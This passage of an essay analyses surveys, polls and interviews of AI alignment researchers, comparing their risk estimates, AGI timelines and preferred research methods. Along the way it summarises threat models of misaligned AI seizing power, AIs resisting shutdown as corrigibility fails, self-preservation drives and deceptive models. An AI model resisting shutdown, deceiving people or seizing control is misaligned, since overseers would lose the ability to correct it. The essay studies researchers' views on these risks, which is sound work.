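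The two surveys also reached different people. Clarke's team did not survey OpenAI or DeepMind, and wrote to several small organizations for which AGI was not the main concern. They looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk, whereas Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics. Bensinger let people write in any probability, while Clarke's team offered a menu that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a menu makes low answers look normal. Nobody has tested how much each difference affected the results.

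Two surveys of overlapping groups, less than a year apart, produced medians that differed by a factor of three. OpenAI's and MIRI's medians in Bensinger's survey differed by slightly less than that, so comparing organizations within one survey is much safer than comparing them across two.

The main purpose of the 2020 survey was to learn what kind of catastrophe people expected. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

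- In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- In another, many AIs accidentally learn during training to seek influence, and people lose control once the AIs are capable enough.
- In a slower version, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
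- The last two were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI.

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Individual respondents disagreed much more than these medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Across the scenarios, the average distance between an answer and the mean ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues compare this with an extreme case in which the respondents split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option. The average distance would then be about 28 points, so the actual distances were about a third to two thirds as large.

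Respondents were also unsure of their answers. On a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die), their median confidence was 2.

The median respondent gave a combined probability of 50% to the first three scenarios, which involve misaligned AI. A large part of the overall risk estimate therefore came from war, misuse or other causes.

Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This scenario is close to the single, unrestrained agent in Cottier and Shah's diagram. If belief in such an agent leads people to theory, the change should have made theory less attractive to many of them. However, the question was about the scenario's share of the total risk. As the authors point out, people may have lowered it only because they had come to expect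 some other catastrophe first. In that case, they would not necessarily have become more confident that capabilities will rise gradually. The survey did not ask whether anyone had changed their research as a result, and the authors published no breakdown by organization.

### Conjecture's staff in April 2023

Conjecture is a for-profit alignment company in London, founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. When Conjecture (2023) polled its own staff, 23 people replied and 22 answered each question about risk. They gave a median probability of 70% and a mean of 59% that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question also covered deliberate misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. Nobody answered below 10% on either question.

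Eighteen people also answered a question from the forecasting website Metaculus about when AGI would arrive. Their medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, and the most common answers were 2030 and 2035. The years by which they were 75% confident that AGI would exist varied much more, from 2029 to 2300. Conjecture thought that its staff had probably anchored on the Metaculus forecast at the time, which was 2031, and this may partly explain why their medians were so close.

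The survey covered most of the company. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous and mostly hostile assessment published two months later, counted at least 22 employees. It also estimated that about a third of the team was developing products. The survey's respondents came from several teams, so some were probably not alignment researchers.

We can test the common explanation against these figures only if we know what Conjecture was researching in April 2023, and its research had recently changed. When it announced its launch a year earlier, its primary goal was prosaic alignment research (Conjecture, 2022). It expected AGI soon and thought that the first AGI would probably use modern machine learning architectures and learning methods. The common explanation attributes these beliefs to prosaic researchers.

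The company's work in its first eight months was more varied than that goal suggests. One interpretability team looked for a better way to divide up a network's internal activity, since a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Others developed the idea that a language model is best understood as a simulator of many possible characters rather than as an agent with goals of its own. An epistemology team studied why alignment is hard and how researchers should approach it. The company also ran Refine, a programme meant to help five newcomers produce radically different research agendas.

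In a retrospective that November, Conjecture (2022) judged that most of this work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. The interpretability work had been of little practical use so far, experienced researchers had not found the simulator idea helpful, and Refine had not produced the new agendas it was meant to. Conjecture still thought the field needed many different approaches, but it lacked the money to pursue them and decided to concentrate on one.

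Conjecture announced its cognitive emulation approach in February 2023. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) calls the race to build the most general and powerful AI as quickly as possible "intrinsically dangerous". Developers usually train a large network and then find out what it can do. Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. It wanted to build systems out of parts that imitate steps of human reasoning, use as little Magic as possible, and keep track of where Magic remained. The builders would then be able to predict what a system could do and keep its abilities within roughly the human range. People would use these limited systems to speed up research on aligning more powerful ones.

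The company still intended to use machine learning. *Conjecture: 2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) describes hybrids of language models and ordinary software. Conjecture trains the models to perform small steps reliably, then combines these into larger tasks. In February 2023 the company also wanted researchers to learn everything they could from existing systems before anyone built more capable ones.

Conjecture's cognitive emulation approach fits neither the prosaic nor the foundational camp. It is an alternative to scaling up today's methods and does not try to align the systems that scaling produces, which rules out the prosaic camp. Its parts include language models, and it does not wait for a theory of agency or goals, so it is not foundational either. A survey that offered only these two camps would have misclassified Conjecture whichever one its staff chose.

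Conjecture is still a counterexample to part of the common explanation. The median estimate of the risk from loss of control was 70% among its staff, the same as among MIRI's researchers in Bensinger's survey. (The questions differed and two years had passed, so the exact match is a coincidence.) Yet the company had not turned to decision theory or similar foundational work. Researchers can therefore be very pessimistic about alignment while working with present-day systems.

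The case is less informative about timelines. The common explanation links short timelines to prosaic work and high difficulty to theory, so it gives no clear prediction for people who hold both beliefs. Conjecture admitted that its path to AGI was slower than the usual one. It compared the difference to the one between AlphaZero, which learned chess by itself, and Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work and was much weaker. With AGI perhaps seven years away, a slower path makes sense only if the faster one is unacceptable or if someone can delay it. Conjecture thought the faster path was unacceptable. It had also begun to work on coordination between AI labs, which it had dismissed as intractable when the company started.

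The timing of Conjecture's change in research is more informative than the survey of its staff. Conjecture described its timelines as short in April and November 2022, and its staff still gave early dates in April 2023. During that period, it replaced a mostly prosaic research program with a different one. The reasons it gave in November were poor results and limited money, neither of which is a belief about timelines. Its short timelines did affect how it worked, since it said that alignment research had to move much faster than traditional science, and it replaced long projects with short ones. The staff may also have become more pessimistic during that year, but there is no earlier survey for comparison.

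A single company is a poor sample, however many of its staff reply. Founders who consider AI extremely dangerous hire people who agree, and those people keep talking to each other, so the survey would probably have given similar results whether or not pessimism generally leads people to this kind of work. The change of agenda may also have affected who was there to answer, since many of the company's interpretability researchers left afterward, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*.

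### What an employer can stand for

MIRI was the best proxy for a method among the organizations in these surveys. In 2021 it was still known mainly for theory, although it had also tried a project closer to machine learning. OpenAI was a reasonable proxy for prosaic research. Readers can't infer a respondent's method from the other affiliations. Open Philanthropy is a funder, and FHI housed philosophers and governance researchers as well as technical ones. Another 17 people gave Bensinger no affiliation. That leaves a comparison between the five people at MIRI and an unstated number at OpenAI.

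People with the same employer could also give quite different answers. Two technical safety researchers at FHI answered 0.1 and 0.4 to Bensinger's question 2. The one who answered 0.1 gave the same pair of answers as a member of FHI's general staff and a strategy researcher who named no employer, though the three probably had different methods.

Estimates may also differ between organizations for reasons other than research method. MIRI's researchers chose to join an organization whose co-founder had argued for years that AI was likely to be disastrous. Their high estimates could reflect that choice, or their colleagues' influence, rather than their research. To separate these effects, a survey would need people who use the same method at different organizations, or different methods at the same one. If theorists at OpenAI and MIRI gave similar estimates and engineers at both gave lower ones,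 that would suggest method explains the difference, whereas finding MIRI's engineers as pessimistic as its theorists would suggest the organization does.

A further problem is that an organization can change its method while keeping its name. Conjecture chose a new approach in February 2023, but anyone who classified its staff by its launch announcement would still have called them prosaic researchers that April. Even now, it mixes approaches. The company says on its website that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within the next decade, and it recommends building systems from components that use language models sparingly.

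No later survey appears to have compared risk estimates between alignment organizations. There are only public statements from 2026, most of them by people at AI developers. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). He is the researcher who told McLean that the best alignment work is now all empirical, so he is another example of a worried researcher who uses prosaic methods.

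IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* also reports Coxon saying that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well. Both companies align models that they build by scaling up current methods. If he is right, organizations can differ in how worried their staff are without differing in method, which is a reason to be careful about attributing the 2021 gap between MIRI and OpenAI to method. But this is the impression of one person, who had just resigned in protest and whose job was training models rather than aligning them.

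People with similar employers can also disagree widely. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that safety staff were overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews therefore can't be used to calculate an average estimate for any of the three companies.

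Seniority may matter as well. According to IBTimes Australia, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If this holds elsewhere, a survey that reached one organization's leaders and another's junior staff would show a difference in pessimism even if views at each level were the same in both. Neither Bensinger nor Clarke's team published results by seniority.

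## Surveys that relate timelines to risk and research priorities

Neither Bensinger nor Clarke's team asked when people expected AGI, so their surveys can't show whether researchers with short timelines are more pessimistic. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees when they expected AGI, how high they estimated the risk to be, and which problems should get more resources. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

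### Dates and risk at the 2026 Summit

The organizers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted as automatable if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used those machines. This definition includes a lot of physical work, and one respondent, who expected robots to be the limiting factor, would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. McLean asked only about cognitive tasks, so his participants' dates are not directly comparable with these.

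| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 replies) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

Nine people answered 70% or more, which raised the mean risk estimate to 34%. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of disasters such as a nuclear war after civilization had collapsed. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One excluded futures in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. These answers therefore measure alignment difficulty even less directly than most risk estimates do.

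People who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher risk estimates. The correlation between the year they expected AGI and their risk estimate was −0.25, where −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling line and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

With only 59 replies, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* to a quantity whose sampling error is roughly normal:

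*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)] = −0.255

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3) = 1/√56, or about 0.134. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.517 to 0.007, which converts back to correlations of about −0.48 to 0.01. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate negative correlation and, just barely, with none. The calculation treats the respondents as a random sample of a larger group, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is greater.

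Even if the true correlation is exactly −0.25, dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² = 0.0625). The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The organizers did not publish the standard deviation of the AGI years, but about four years would fit the spread in the table. On these figures, each additional year before AGI goes with a risk estimate about 1.5 points lower (0.25 × 24/4), so someone who expected AGI in 2031 would on average give an estimate 7 or 8 points higher than someone who expected it in 2036. The middle half of the risk estimates covers 36 points, so most of the disagreement about risk is between people with similar timelines.

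If people with shorter timelines gave higher risk estimates, that would not show that they think alignment is harder, because they also expect less time to prepare. Differences in how likely respondents think AGI is before 2100 probably explain little of any such link, since the latest median anyone gave was 2045.

People with similar medians can also disagree about how likely a long wait is, as Conjecture's staff did. One person's range can be wide too. In January 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence at 10% by 2027 and at 90% only by 2195. The choice between theory and quicker projects depends on the probability of long timelines, as in the earlier example of expected gains, but the Summit's organizers asked only for the years with a 25% and a 50% chance.

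### Priorities, but not methods

The organizers also asked whether the community working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources "on the current margin" to various problems. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They most favored adding resources to work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a group of people uses AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. This problem averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources.

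People whose median year for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while people with later medians leaned substantially towards fewer. The overall median was 2033, so at most 29 people were in the earlier group. If the two groups were about equal in size, the later group must have averaged below roughly −0.27 to produce the overall average.

This is the survey's clearest evidence that timelines affect what people want to work on, but it concerns how much work to do on misalignment, not which method to use. Someone who answered "much more" might want to fund monitoring at AI companies, decision theory or a campaign to slow AI development. One respondent thought a slowdown or pause should have been its own category.

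The answers also don't fit the common explanation very well. At the Summit, people with later timelines wanted to move resources away from misalignment altogether. They might still prefer theory for the remaining misalignment work, but nobody asked them whether they did.

Factors other than method could reasonably explain this pattern. People who expect AGI in 2040 may think others can do much of the alignment work later, when they know more about the systems. They may also think misalignment already gets enough attention compared with other dangers. One respondent said their answers mostly reflected which problems seemed neglected.

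People could also read the question in two ways. A critic of the survey suspected that some respondents wanted more money for every problem, while others assumed a fixed budget. With a fixed budget, respondents have to mark something down, even a problem they consider very important. This could explain the slightly negative average for misaligned AI. It would explain the difference between the timeline groups only if people with later timelines were more likely to assume a fixed budget.

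In a separate question, respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields that should get significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. The survey listed all technical research as a single option, so the answers don't distinguish between prosaic and foundational work.

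In memos they wrote for the event, some attendees treated automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the work, as a viable strategy. Others doubted that it differed much from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. This disagreement could affect how a theorist responds to short timelines, because Nesov's defence of unfinished theory depends on successfully handing the work over to AI systems. The organizers did not ask about the disagreement in the survey.

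### Who attended the Summit

One critic objected that the organizers had selected attendees partly for agreeing with views common at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House, an Oxford office used by effective altruism organizations. The critic guessed that people with these views account for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic also said that widely read memos by prominent community members had promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then ranked highest.

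An organizer replied that the description of the attendees was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos influenced the results less than the critic implied. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent. Many respondents had probably already thought about these questions, and many probably answered before reading the memos.

A second critic said the organizer had misunderstood the point, since several other groups also care about existential risk. The critic named the circles around MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning researchers, Anthropic, and people working on the social and political side of AI safety. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five were decently represented, but didn't say which.

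This matters for the common explanation because MIRI was the best example of a foundational camp in the earlier surveys. If few people from its circle attended, the survey could miss even a large difference between theorists and everyone else. The organizers did not publish results by employer or research method, so readers can't check whether this happened.

Selection can also distort the correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates. Suppose that half of all people expect AGI soon, half think the risk is high, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Suppose also that people join the field if they hold at least one of these beliefs. Everyone in the field with a late date then thinks the risk is high, compared with only half of those with an early date. Within the field, later dates would have a correlation of +0.5 with higher risk estimates.

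Real selection is less strict but probably works in the same direction, since people who think AGI is both distant and safe have little reason to attend a summit on existential security. The negative link between AGI dates and risk could therefore be stronger in a broader population than at the Summit. However, a stronger link among outsiders would be weak evidence about alignment researchers, who have gone through much of the same selection.

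### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) comes closer to testing the common explanation, because the company asked alignment researchers both about AGI and about how promising different kinds of research are. About 125 researchers took part, mostly after seeing a post on the forum LessWrong. In its invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers*, AE Studio offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organization for each completed survey.

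Participants rated their agreement with various statements on a five-point scale, including that there would be AGI within the next five years. They then predicted what the alignment community believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly thought that most other researchers did. Bensinger had similarly misjudged colleagues' beliefs in 2017.

The participants also rated several types of research. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by attempts to control AI directly, such as removing deception or fine-tuning a model's behaviour. They were less keen on getting AI to solve alignment, and least keen on theory, which included provably safe designs and corrigibility. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, told AE Studio in a reply that its summer 2024 applicants and interested mentors had similar priorities. Neither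 MATS's reply nor AE Studio's write-up relates these preferences to AGI timelines.

The group as a whole preferred empirical work and believed that AGI was more than five years away. This suggests that people can prefer prosaic research without having very short timelines. But the statement about AGI is a crude measure, because someone who expected AGI in seven years could disagree with it as strongly as someone who expected it in fifty. That difference could matter a great deal for theoretical work.

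The nearest that AE Studio came to relating time to method was a correlation of 0.19 between support for theory and a measure of impatience. Participants chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Researchers use such choices to estimate a discount rate *k*, usually with the formula

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *V* is the present value of an amount *A* that arrives after a delay *D*. If *k* is 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 now. People with higher values of *k* were slightly more favourable to theory. AE Studio suggested that they might feel less urgency about alignment, and so be more open to research without an immediate use.

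That interpretation is weak. Someone can be impatient about money and still think AGI is near or far. The opposite result would be just as easy to predict, since theory takes longer to pay off and ought to appeal to patient people. The correlation is also small and uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.35 in a sample of 125 people. AE Studio described the project as exploratory and examined many relationships. Among 100 pairs of unrelated measures, about three would show a correlation at least this strong by chance.

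AE Studio's existing data allow a better test. The code repository *alignment survey dashboard* contains the anonymized answers and the software for the company's analysis tool, so anyone could compare the AGI answers of people who rated theory highly with those of people who didn't. One commenter who split the sample differently found that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

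The sample is about the right size for this. A survey needs roughly 123 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25 at the 5% significance level. However, the comparison would sort people by the research they consider promising, not the research they do. An interpretability researcher may think highly of theory but leave it to someone with more talent for mathematics. Finding no correlation would also be inconclusive, because responses to the AGI statement don't separate people with moderate timelines from those with long ones.

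The sample might not represent the field, either. One critic, who quit the survey partway through because it was too long, expected most respondents to be junior people who placed a low value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and more than twenty other organizations or programmes. Nobody named MIRI as their employer, although some participants chose not to say where they worked. A comparison using these data could therefore miss the most prominent foundational group, as the Summit survey may have done.

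### A divide among AI experts at large

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and described two clusters of belief. In the "AI as a controllable tool" view, future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and warnings of catastrophe are mostly exaggerated. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. The survey covered AI experts in general, so alignment researchers may not be divided in the same way.

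Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where Field did the research. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

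Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for seven of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
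| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off badly behaved AIs | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The statement about existing paradigms directly measures belief in paradigm continuity, and safety researchers agreed with it more than the other groups did. That fits the idea that people who expect AGI from present methods are more likely to take up AI safety, but it doesn't show that prosaic alignment researchers agree with the statement more than foundational ones. All the averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people, which is too few to compare theorists with engineers even if the group included both.

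The two clusters are groups of beliefs, and they don't show that experts fall into two separate groups. Field drew a network that connected two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. Correlations of that strength mean that people who accept one statement are somewhat more likely to accept another, but many respondents could hold some beliefs from each cluster or be neutral about most of them. The average response to the statement that AIs will be tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral.

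Field's results on "timelines" can also mislead, because he asked when people should build AGI, not when they expected it. Someone can expect AGI in 2030 and wish it would come in 2100, so these answers can't replace forecasts. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to hold the tool view, and most safety researchers wanted it eventually but not soon.

Field argues that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. His main example is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as their own survival. He writes in his abstract that 21% of respondents had heard of the term, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, leaving about 16% who knew a little about it. Respondents who knew the term better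 were slightly less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23).

The direction of causation is unclear, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four short texts about AI, including a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. The texts changed opinions very little, and the differences between their effects were too small to be conclusive. This result gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, although reading a short text is a poor substitute for years of exposure to a field.

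Unfamiliarity with the standard arguments is even less likely to explain disputes within alignment research, since MIRI's theorists and the people who train language models at Anthropic have mostly heard those arguments. They also mostly agree that catastrophe is a serious possibility, so both camps would tend to respond similarly to the statements that separate safety researchers from other experts. Field's survey mainly helps explain why someone becomes an alignment researcher at all.

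Field also discusses a distinction by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that is closer to the one between prosaic and foundational research. Researchers who take Steinhardt's "engineering" approach start with problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while those who take his "philosophy" approach start with very advanced systems and use thought experiments, even ones that would be implausible for present systems. Field describes his own divide as related to Steinhardt's but distinct. He found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about empirical machine learning, but he did not ask anyone which of Steinhardt's approaches they used.

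### Recent polls on method

None of these surveys reports how alignment researchers' timelines vary with their methods. In 2026, CaML, an organization that wants AI systems to have broad compassion, began polling people on disputed questions in alignment. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) put seven statements to readers in June. None was about when AGI will arrive, but some dealt more directly with research methods than the Summit survey did.

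One statement was that robust alignment requires alignment work during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The commenter Michael Dickens thought that no current approach would work and that any solution would look completely different. Brazilek replied that this view belonged on the "disagree" side, along with the view that later training is sufficient. Someone who thinks later training is sufficient and someone who thinks the field needs a new paradigm would therefore give the same answer, even though they disagree about most of what divides the camps.

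In July, CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* included the claim that understanding how language models learn is underrated compared with work on instilling particular behaviours. CaML's example was singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. The poll contrasts theory with engineering, but both concern present-day systems, so a researcher working on either could belong to the prosaic camp.

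One participant argued for foundational research in a comment, because they considered reinforcement learning very dangerous and thought interpretability was probably insufficient. They also said that hardly anyone was working on the theory of agents, so critics could not be sure it was intractable. These reasons concern difficulty and neglect, and would apply whether the person expected AGI in five years or thirty.

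CaML also polls a panel, which had 15 members in July, including the writer Scott Alexander and Jeff Sebo of New York University. "Alignment researcher" is therefore a broad category here. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports on 14 polls of a 14-person panel and describes them as a first attempt to generate discussion. Even if every panel member also gave a year for AGI, a correlation among 15 people would have to be stronger than about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero, which is twice the correlation at the Summit.

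## Polls, interviews and debates on specific arguments

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that building AGI will kill everyone. Because it is a list, other researchers can say exactly which points they accept, and eight members of DeepMind's alignment team did so the same year.

### The DeepMind team's poll

The eight respondents anonymously rated each item from "agree" to "disagree" and added comments. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) lists nine items with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement, and sixteen as the most controversial. The team works on machine learning systems, so the poll shows how much of the pessimistic case a group of prosaic alignment researchers accepts.

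They accepted several of the main reasons for thinking alignment is hard, including inner misalignment, in which a system trained on even an exact and simple measure of success ends up pursuing something else. One respondent was unsure about the strong version of this claim, because training on a measure usually makes a system pursue that measure more, but agreed that inner alignment doesn't happen automatically.

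Another accepted item is that alignment has no ground truth. A chess program can learn from who won the game, but developers have no similarly reliable signal of whether an AI's answer is aligned, because they can only record what the answer looks like and how people respond to it.

The team also mostly accepted that corrigibility is unnatural for an AI that chooses its actions by their consequences. Such an AI has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. But one respondent thought developers could avoid building AIs that reason this way about everything. Another disagreed with the view, which they attributed to Yudkowsky, that all capable systems tend towards pure consequentialism.

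The team's list of implications for its own work includes interpretability, better monitoring of what models can do, feedback on a model's reasoning process, limits on how much a model knows about its own situation, and cooperation between developers to avoid unaligned AGI. None of this requires a theory of agency first, although according to the common explanation, people who accept these arguments should be drawn to foundational research.

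The clearest disagreement was about the "pivotal act". Yudkowsky argues that building one safe AGI is not enough because someone else will then build an unsafe one. He thinks the first group must use its AGI for some large task that prevents this, and the usual example is destroying the world's advanced computer chips. Most of the team agreed that the period of acute risk has to end somehow, but they did not think a few people had to end it with one dramatic act. One respondent thought an AGI would do more good by explaining the risks, improving regulation or advancing alignment research. The respondent also expected most of the world to oppose building an extremely ambitious AGI and to be content with more limited systems.

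This dispute affects how difficult alignment looks. An AI that can destroy the world's chips is powerful enough to be very dangerous, and developers would have to align it before using it. An AI that helps people to negotiate, regulate and do research might be much weaker. Two people who agree on how hard it is to align an AI of any given strength could still disagree about how hard the task is, because they disagree about how strong the AI has to be. Of the five team members who commented on the claim that a weak or narrow system can't end the danger, three disagreed with it.

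The team also split on whether capabilities generalize further than alignment. The worry is that an AI in unfamiliar situations will keep its skills but stop behaving well. One respondent mostly agreed, but found some hope in people's ability to carry their values into new situations. A related item was the claim that general intelligence has a simple core and alignment does not. A respondent who mostly agreed still thought that "help this agent" seemed fairly simple.

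Some disagreements were about what a research method could achieve. Yudkowsky claims that developers have no general way to give a system a particular inner property or to check that it has one. Three of the commenters agreed or mostly agreed, while two mostly disagreed because they thought interpretability could solve the problem. People who agree about the danger can still choose different methods because they expect different results from them.

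### Agreeing with a statement but not its conclusion

The team found that people often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky stated it but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. Many of these cases were rated in the middle of the scale. The team wrote that separate scores for the statement and its implications would have been better.

Taken alone, the ratings on Yudkowsky's item about the limits of interpretability make the four commenters look more pessimistic than they were. Yudkowsky argues that discovering that a moderately powerful AI plans to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a more powerful one that doesn't. All four mostly agreed, but added that interpretability would still be valuable. One pointed out that conclusive evidence of such a plan would transform the debate among AI developers and governments. Another hoped that interpretability would help researchers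 avoid training the dangerous AI in the first place.

Each row in the published tables is sorted from most agreement to most disagreement, so a column does not correspond to a person. Readers therefore can't check whether the people who rejected the pivotal act were also the ones who expected gradual progress. Some respondents rated short summaries, while others went back to Yudkowsky's text. None of the 43 summaries includes an estimate of when AGI will arrive, so readers can't use the poll to link any of these opinions to timelines.

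Victoria Krakovna, who ran the poll, commented on it about a year later. She had not repeated it, but she expected the overall pattern still to hold for the team, perhaps with slightly more disagreement. She found the best language models surprisingly non-consequentialist for how capable they were, and thought their ability to deceive had so far lagged a little behind their usefulness for alignment research. She also felt somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. By then the team was working on nearly everything in its list of implications.

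Krakovna had hoped other groups would run the same poll. A few people asked for the template, but as far as she knew nobody used it. If MIRI's researchers had answered the same 43 questions, with separate scores for the implications, their answers would probably have been the best available test of which beliefs divide the camps.

### McLean's seventeen interviews

McLean covered more organizations and recorded his participants' names, which lets readers compare some participants' beliefs with their work. Between March 2023 and February 2024, he interviewed three people from Google DeepMind, two from the alignment non-profit FAR AI, and others from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research, EleutherAI, Open Philanthropy and the research group Epoch AI. He also interviewed two professors, a doctoral student and an organizer of the campaign group Pause AI.

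The participants disagreed more than McLean had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble present language models, and four thought it would be quite different. Four thought it likely that AI would quickly become far more capable than people once it could do AI research (a "hard takeoff"), and one thought this unlikely. Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI seizes power, and two rejected it. These are minimum counts, because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone.

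Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the takeover story, thought it relied on an outdated picture of AI as a genie that takes every wish too literally. If someone asks a language model for a short program that prints a greeting, the model usually writes what the person wanted, even if they don't spell out a long list of conditions. Turner thought an AI could still take over, but only if a human told it to.

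People who doubted that language models would lead directly to human-level AI did not generally turn to theory. Adam Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt, for example, both favoured practical research that can start with existing systems. Gleave said that developers might run out of training data before reaching human-level AI, and he wanted more research on robustness, which makes AI systems harder to trick. Greenblatt thought that models might need to reason in ways that words can't express, and he worked on precautions against AIs that try to get around human control.

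But their doubts were fairly mild. Of the four people who discussed whether human-level AI would use neural networks at all, three said it most likely would. David Krueger, the least sure, gave a 60–80% chance that it would rely mainly on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A person can expect language models to be superseded and still expect much of today's machine learning to remain relevant. Deeper doubts would favour foundational research, but few of McLean's participants seem to have had them.

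Expecting a rapid takeoff did not lead people to favour theory either. Ajeya Cotra, Krueger and Evan Hubinger all thought that AI systems would cross a critical threshold when they became able to do AI research. Krueger thought the transition from a world that still looks normal to one with out-of-control superhuman AI could well take less than a month, while Cotra expected it to take several months to two years. Yet Cotra wanted more testing of models' outward behaviour, and Hubinger thought empirical work was the best kind.

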